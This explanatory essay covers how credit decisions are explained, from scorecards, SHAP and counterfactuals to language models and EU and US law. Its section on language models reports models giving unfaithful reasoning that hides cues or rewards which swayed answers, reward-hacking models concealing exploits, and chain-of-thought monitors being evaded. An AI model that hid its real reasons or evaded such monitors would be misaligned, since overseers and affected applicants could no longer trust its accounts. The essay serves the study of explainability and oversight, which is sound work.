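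The same experiment shows how explanations can help people. For the two Black students in the published examples, the counterfactuals included being white. People could therefore see that the model's predictions depended on race without reading its 941 internal weights.

### Models simple enough to read

A model that people can follow directly doesn't need a second method to explain it. The traditional example in lending is the scorecard, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about the applicant. Other examples are short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees.

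The bank could replace the invented model with a scorecard that starts at 710 and subtracts 80 for a missed payment and 40 for a short address history. The four possible applicants would score 710, 670, 630 and 590. Each score differs from the original by 10 points, but all four decisions stay the same. Each fault now lowers the score by the same amount whatever else is in the file, so the order in which the faults are considered no longer matters. The missed payment accounts for 80 points whether or not the reference applicant has a short address history.

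Newer readable models are more flexible. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results. It builds the curves from many tiny decision trees, working through the features one at a time for up to ten thousand rounds. A person can look at the curve for address history and see how many points each extra month is worth. But a model of a readable type can still be hard to read because, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out, rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow.

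Even when a model is simple enough to read, somebody has to choose which explanation to give. Every explanation of the woman's score so far has come from the original model, which has only three deductions. They all describe the calculation correctly, but they would lead her to different conclusions about what mattered and what to do next. Each depends on a choice of method, reference applicant, neighbourhood size or distance measure. If the bank publishes all three deductions, she can at least check its choice and work out the alternatives herself. With a complicated model, she has to rely on the explanation the bank selects.

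### When methods disagree

Data scientists often find that explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

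The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. One was German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants using 20 features. Another had seven features describing criminal defendants whose risk of reoffending was scored by COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings of the features. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank. It also tended to increase with the complexity of the model. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely.

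The interviewees expected different methods to rank the same features highest, but not to produce the same numbers, because they knew that the methods measure different things. In a separate online study, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

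*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may make the results less confusing, but two methods can agree on a misleading answer. It would be better to measure which explanation is more faithful to the model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) do this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations alone and checking them on data the explanations did not cover.

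Selbæk and Hammer tried the test on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, and found that no method was always best. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. On real data, where features tend to be related, SHAP did best. They also deliberately damaged some explanations to see whether existing quality measures would detect it. Measures of simplicity scored the damaged versions higher, so a bank that chose explanations for their simplicity could end up with worse ones.

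### What common attribution methods can't guarantee

Some of the trouble is mathematical and would remain even if everybody agreed on one method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a person who sees only an attribution can tell how the model would respond to a change in one feature. They proved that the person can't count on doing better than random guessing under these conditions:

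- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score in the reference data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and in quite another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.
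- The feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values.
- The reference data include values of the feature outside the range that the person is asking about.

An applicant can't tell from a feature's share of her score whether changing that feature would raise the score. Suppose the score depends only on years at the current address. She has been there for two years and scores 600, while people in the reference data score 640 on average. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference, so the share of the address history is −40. It would be −40 whether the model gave her 630 points after three years or 570.

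The theorem describes the worst case across a family of models, so a particular SHAP explanation may still be better than a random guess. If the model is linear, common attribution methods give the right answer. The theorem also does not cover the invented model, because that model's features are yes-or-no facts, but the share of 0 for the address history is misleading in much the same way.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results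 suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It suggests giving shares to groups of features as well as to individual features. For the loan applicant, this would mean reporting 60 points for the missed payment, 20 for the address history and 40 for having both, which is more informative than any split of the total between the two.

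Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They calculate that if a fairly smooth model with ten features of interest responds to small changes in them, about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting it. A bank can easily do this with its own scoring program, but an applicant cannot run the program and so still depends on the bank to ask the right question.

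### Who chooses the explanation

A bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations like this, in which the parties have opposing interests, from those in which everyone wants the same thing. Engineers looking for a bug, for example, want the most revealing explanation they can get.

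According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among explanations without lying. It can pick the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and even the model. On one medical dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it. On the German Credit dataset, a typical black-box model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

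Suppose, in the loan example, that recent immigrants often have short address histories, and that the bank would rather not draw attention to this. It could compare the applicant with other people who have short address histories. The missed payment would then get all 100 points and the address history none, even though the bank's arithmetic would be correct. Developers can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model appear fair.

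Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should test the model directly. The examiner would need to run cases through the model even to check whether the bank's explanations match its decisions, and anyone who can do that can look for discrimination without the explanations. This is a strong argument for leaving the search for unfair patterns to auditors. A letter of reasons can still alert the applicant to an error in her file, whatever the bank's motive, but only to an error the bank chooses to mention.

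### The case for using only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the more radical argument that organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

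The argument begins with how faithfully a simple explanation matches the black box. If the match were perfect, the explanation could replace the model. Otherwise the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even when it gives the same prediction as the model, it may rely on different factors. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in American data, so a rule based on race could approximate a model that uses only age and criminal record. Anyone who took that rule for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

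Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that COMPAS was no more accurate on data from one Florida county than three rules found by a learning algorithm. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A defendant could check that prediction in a few seconds.

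Rudin attributes the popularity of black boxes partly to money. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Finding a good set of short rules is also hard. One approach minimises the model's error rate plus a penalty for each rule. A penalty of 0.01 means accepting up to one percentage point more error to remove a rule. There are too many possible rule lists to check them all, although better algorithms have made some of these problems manageable.

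The paper considers two possible laws. One would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

These proposals are harder to accept if readable models are less accurate than black boxes. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability, at least for data organised into meaningful features, as credit files are. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by no more than 1 per cent on the same data. Readable results helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

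Other papers still describe the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as normal. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, says that more accurate models are generally less explainable, particularly on complex tasks. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the question contentious and notes that it is hard to settle without an objective measure of interpretability.

The best-known evidence that black-box models are more accurate in lending is a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC in that comparison. AUC is the chance that a model will rank a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. If a scorecard ranked 75 of every 100 such pairs correctly, a gain of four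 points would raise that to 79. Accuracy matters to applicants as well as banks, because a bank using a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid.

Both kinds of model have improved since 2015. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests from 2023 in which the Explainable Boosting Machine performed about as well as XGBoost, a widely used black-box method. Studies outside lending also tend to find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were only slightly more accurate. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off, and found that readable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

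*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets and suggests that which method works best depends on the data. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting a quantity. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that searched for especially compact models also took much longer to train.

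The study compared readable methods with one another, so it doesn't measure what a bank would lose by giving up its black box. But it does show that one poor result doesn't prove readable models inadequate. A bank would have to try several on its own data. Rudin's weaker proposal would require the bank to do this and publish the results, and the extra computing time is justified when the decisions affect thousands of borrowers. A complete ban is harder to defend on this evidence, because a gap of several points may remain in some cases, and someone would have to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a model that applicants can check.

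## Explanations from language models

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model receives the woman's application form, six months of bank statements and a letter about the missed payment, and it writes a paragraph recommending refusal. The bank now gets a fluent explanation automatically, but it is much harder to find out whether the explanation is true.

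The methods for explaining scoring models work poorly on language models, mainly because her file is now a long text. If it has 2,000 words and each word counts as a feature, the number of combinations of present and missing words has 603 digits. SHAP could sample some of them, but a letter with half its words deleted is gibberish, and a model's response to gibberish reveals little about its response to a real letter. Counterfactuals are almost too easy to find, since deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

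Shapley values are also hard to apply to a language model's output, because they divide up a number and the output is text. Researchers can use the probability that the next word is "refuse", but the model could express a refusal in many other words. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model run twice on the same input can give different outputs and different explanations.

Unlike a scoring program, a language model can write its own account. Explanations of what it does can come from three places:

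- **Self-explanation:** the model's reply when someone asks why it gave an answer.
- **Chain of thought:** the intermediate reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.
- **Internals:** what researchers can read from the numbers inside the model while it runs.

### Asking the model afterwards

If the bank asks the model why it recommended refusal, the model writes a plausible reply the same way it writes everything else. It has no log of its own calculations to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* says such replies are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and warns that a model may invent reasons or give the ones its user seems to want. Asking for an explanation along with the answer can also make the answer less accurate.

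Some self-explanations can be checked. The bank could ask the model which change to the file would have reversed its recommendation, make that change, and submit the new file in a fresh conversation. If the model still recommends refusal, its explanation was wrong. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. The bank can't check a free-form explanation as definitively, and the study found no reason to trust one more.

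Newer evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations raised the accuracy of predictions for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So self-explanations contain information about how a model decides, but the applicant can't tell whether hers is misleading.

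### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, but they can plant one and see whether the model mentions it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggested. The cue probably caused the switch.
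4. Read the chain of thought from the second run. If it never mentions the cue, it has left out something that changed the answer.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. They found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned the cues. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested six cues on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. They also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

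Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times in response to the five cues that consisted of added text. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7 per cent of these cases.

| Cue | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
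| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's data reveal the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended little on model size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which each have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

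These percentages depend on the method as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its score in 2025, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same texts by another method, which began with a search for key phrases, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some of the switches may also be coincidences, because a model's answer can vary randomly between runs. In all the experiments, though, models often failed to mention something that had influenced their answer.

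Final answers, which are what users normally see, omit the cue much more often than chains of thought do. A rough keyword search found some mention of the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A loan applicant given only the final answer would miss most of the disclosures in the reasoning.

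*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right in some cases, since a model might recheck an answer because of the professor's opinion, find a good argument for it, and report that argument accurately. But an explanation that is incomplete can be as serious a problem as one that is false. If a remark about the applicant's religion tipped the model towards refusal, a paragraph about her debts could be entirely true and still omit what she most needed to know.

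The hint experiment also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Planting a cue can reveal this.
- The model needs to write something in order to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers can delete or corrupt some of the steps and see whether the answer gets worse as it should.
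- The wording carries hidden information. Researchers can paraphrase the text, and if performance drops although the meaning is the same, the exact words were doing some of the work.

### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for detecting misbehaviour. If a model tampers with 100 files and its reasoning reveals this in 60 cases, a monitor (an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious) could catch those 60. But a 60 per cent chance of a true explanation is not much use to an applicant who has only one decision to understand.

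Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and other research groups, argue for monitoring on these grounds in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They note that misbehaving models have written things as blunt as "Let's hack", and they give two reasons why a model's plans might show up in its text.

Language models reason in writing mainly because hard tasks require it. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Information can pass from earlier layers to later ones but not back again, so the model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write down an intermediate result. It can then read that result back in at the first layer and continue, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. If a harmful plan needs enough steps,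 some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the text. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, because they learned from human language.

Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part will appear, or that people will understand it. Some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against treating a clean chain of thought as strong evidence of safety, and they list several developments that could make monitoring less effective:

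- Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no reason to keep its working in readable English.
- Training the reasoning text to look good may teach a model to hide its intentions while it goes on behaving in the same way.
- Training the final answers to look good may have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning.
- New designs may let models do long calculations internally, without writing anything down.

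OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitors which read only the chain of thought generally did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared chains of thought of the same length, but it remained in two tests. In both, a planted cue shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. In the test where the cue was a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than Sol's did, an improvement that a monitor reading only the chain of thought would miss.

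Astra can also do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI measured this control by telling models how to write their chain of thought, for example in alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When told not to reason about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This shows that a chain of thought can be entirely unrelated to the answer that follows. It doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a hard problem, because trivia needs little working.

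OpenAI doesn't know why control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training, and quite confident that a change of design isn't responsible. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still readable, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

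The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that models can be trained to be easier to monitor, including models that had become harder to monitor. Whether the gains persist after further training is still unknown. Better monitors would also not help when a chain of thought adds no information to the prompt. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that the method needed significant technical advances before it could support a robust safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

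### Reading the model's internals

If the written reasoning may be missing or misleading, researchers can try to read the calculation itself. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The numbers mean nothing to a reader on their own. One common way to make sense of them works like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
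2. Train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary that it learns. In symbols, activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a pattern and nearly all the amounts *a* are zero.
3. Look at the passages in which a pattern is strongest and give it a label, such as "security bypass".
4. Estimate how much the output would change if each pattern were slightly stronger or weaker, and trace the links from pattern to pattern.

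Researchers also call these patterns features, although they are internal to the model, unlike inputs such as length of residence. To make the tracing manageable, *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the model with more readable components that imitate them, then graphs the steps that lead to an output. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations also applies to this graph, which may be wrong wherever the replacements behave differently from the original parts.

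Tracing can find a reason that the model's answer leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and asked it to use a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" from that calculation had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

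The researchers first suspected this from a newer method, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

A description can fit the activations and still be wrong about what they do, so the researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description suggested that Claude was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's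 own activations at the end of the first line. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time and some lines came out garbled.

Another intervention provides stronger evidence because the edit didn't contain the result the researchers were looking for. They asked Claude for an odd number, under a hidden instruction that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, so the description had apparently captured something that affected Claude's choice.

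### How much the internals explain

The available figures measure how well the methods reproduce activations, and it is easy to mistake this for how much behaviour they explain. Natural language autoencoders reach a score of 0.6 to 0.8 on the following scale:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0.7 means that, at one layer of the model, the method's error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the mean. It doesn't mean that the method explains 70 per cent of the model's decisions. The missing 30 per cent could be irrelevant to a particular loan refusal or contain the whole reason for it.

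The descriptions also contain many false statements. In the couplet example, the description quoted phrases that weren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text more reliable than isolated ones. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning.

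Even so, Anthropic used these methods in practice in 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the users as non-native speakers. This led staff to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company also used such descriptions to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, partly to look for signs that the models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to audit Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary. OpenAI, which has relied heavily on reading chains of thought, is investigating monitors that read activations.

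A bank is unlikely to do any of this for each applicant. It would need access to the model's internals, which it doesn't have if it uses the model through another company's service. It would also need a lot of computation, because a natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation.

### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

A language model that writes a new explanation for each person might write better ones for some groups than for others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this with 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The prompts in each pair differed only in details, mainly the name, that signalled a person's gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model to explain it. Five models answered, giving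 400 pairs of explanations.

Strictly, these were justifications, because the models hadn't made the decisions. Veldanda compared them on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, hedging and reading level, and reported statistically significant differences on all eight. Effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) ranged from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

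These figures are much less informative than they look. Veldanda tested whether the typical size of the differences, ignoring direction, was above zero. Any two texts will differ a little in length, so the test was bound to find that it was. The effect size was the average size of the differences divided by the standard deviation of those sizes. If the groups were treated identically and the differences were just noise following a bell curve, this calculation would give about 1.3, which is higher than any effect size in the study. The study also had no pairs of names from the same group, which are needed to show how much explanations vary when group membership doesn't change.

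The results that show the direction of each difference are more useful. Of 25 such comparisons, four were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but this comparison used only eight pairs of prompts. None of the differences between racial minorities and white people was significant.

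The choice of model may matter more. The two explanations in a pair differed by 74 words on average for Qwen3 32B and by 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda also instructed two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally well to everyone, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level. The study hasn't established that language models systematically explain worse to minorities, but a bank could easily run the same test on its own model with the missing comparison added.

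### What a rule could ask for

No developer can currently give a complete and faithful account of why a language model produced a given output, so a rule that demanded one would either ban these models or encourage deployers to make up explanations. A rule could instead require deployers to test the reasons they give for a decision rather than repeat the model's own explanation. A bank that uses a model to assess car loans, for example, would keep the exact text and model version behind each decision. Before telling an applicant that her short address history counted against her, it would run her file 50 times unchanged and 50 times with a longer history. If the model recommended refusal in 45 of the first set and 10 of the second, the bank could truthfully give that reason. A hundred runs would be a modest expense for a car loan. However, the bank would find only the influences it tested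 for, so the rule might have to specify some that must be tested, such as religion.

The bank could also use the language model only to extract facts from the documents, and leave the decision to a scorecard. Young describes a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a short computer program and the program computes the answer. Anyone can then check the calculation. The model may still extract a fact wrongly, but the applicant can spot such an error by comparing the list of facts with her own records.

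A rule for developers would have to deal with the model as a whole. Davies and Bearman propose that they disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model does on a set of faithfulness tests covering all three kinds of failure
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitors
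- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported all five, but no single company had reported them all. Davies and Bearman would let developers choose their own tests, so that methods can improve and are harder to game. This makes results difficult to compare, since even Young's two ways of judging the same texts gave results 13 percentage points apart. Disclosure alone also has limited effect, since OpenAI published Astra's decline and still released the model.

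Requiring developers to show every user the raw chain of thought could backfire. Developers would have a strong reason to train it to look harmless, which could make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation either way. Davies and Bearman would let only qualified outsiders see it, partly because rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models and partly because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

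## What the law requires to be explained

Legal duties to explain AI differ in who receives the explanation and in whether it covers one decision or the whole system. A woman who is refused a car loan needs to know why. The bank needs the developer to explain what the scoring program can do and how to read its output. A regulator may need enough detail to examine the whole program or to settle a dispute about one applicant.

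Regulation B, which covers credit refusals in the United States, is the oldest of the main rules. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and the AI Act of 2024. Colorado and California have new rules on automated decisions, both due to apply from 1 January 2027.

| Who receives it | One decision | The system as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Regulation B refusal notice; GDPR right of access; AI Act Article 86; Colorado notice after an adverse outcome; California right of access | GDPR notice about data collection; California notice before use |
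| Deployer | Colorado draft rule on finding the main factors behind an output | AI Act Articles 13 and 14; Colorado developer documentation |
| Regulator or court | Material that a company withholds as a trade secret under the GDPR | AI Act Article 11 |

The law mostly gives people affected by a decision the right to have that one decision explained. Developers mostly have to explain the whole system to deployers and regulators.

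### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a dispute over a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. A mobile operator refused to give the customer, identified as CK, a contract or to extend one because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment.

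CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company had given her only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that she couldn't tell from what she had been given how the company had arrived at the score.

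Winning did CK little good. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing new. She challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to say what the company owed her. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
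- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court also found signs that the information CK had received was wrong. That information showed her to have very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for 10 euros a month, so even a perfect explanation of the score she was given would not have explained the refusal.

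The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and the Court ruled on 27 February 2025. CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and it had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. A complex formula would not be enough by itself, nor would a detailed description of every step. A company still has this duty when its system is complicated.

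The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the car loan applicant that a longer address history would have got her the loan. The Court left it to the judges in Vienna to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, including why this differed from the score it had sent CK. But she can't easily check whether the new explanation is true. Other people's scores, the item on the expert's list that would help her most, contain those people's personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret.

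Under the Court's ruling, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must hand them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. This arrangement seems sensible, since an authority with the formula and a sample of scores could test an explanation much better than CK could. It is also slow, as more than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, which sent the case back to Vienna.

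The right also has a large gap, because it covers only fully automated decisions. A bank whose loan officers really decide for themselves owes no explanation under it. But a credit agency can't rely on this gap just because another company makes the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

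### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act partly fills the gap, because Article 86 also applies when a system only supports a human decision. The duties in question attach to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except for fraud detection, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing industry's association, confirms. Sovrano and colleagues find three layers of explanation duties in the Act:

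- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the developer prepares technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, the developer gives deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, capabilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people should oversee it.
- Under Article 86, the deployer gives an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision, so that she can contest it.

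Article 86 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*.

All of these requirements were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force six days before that date. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), the main high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

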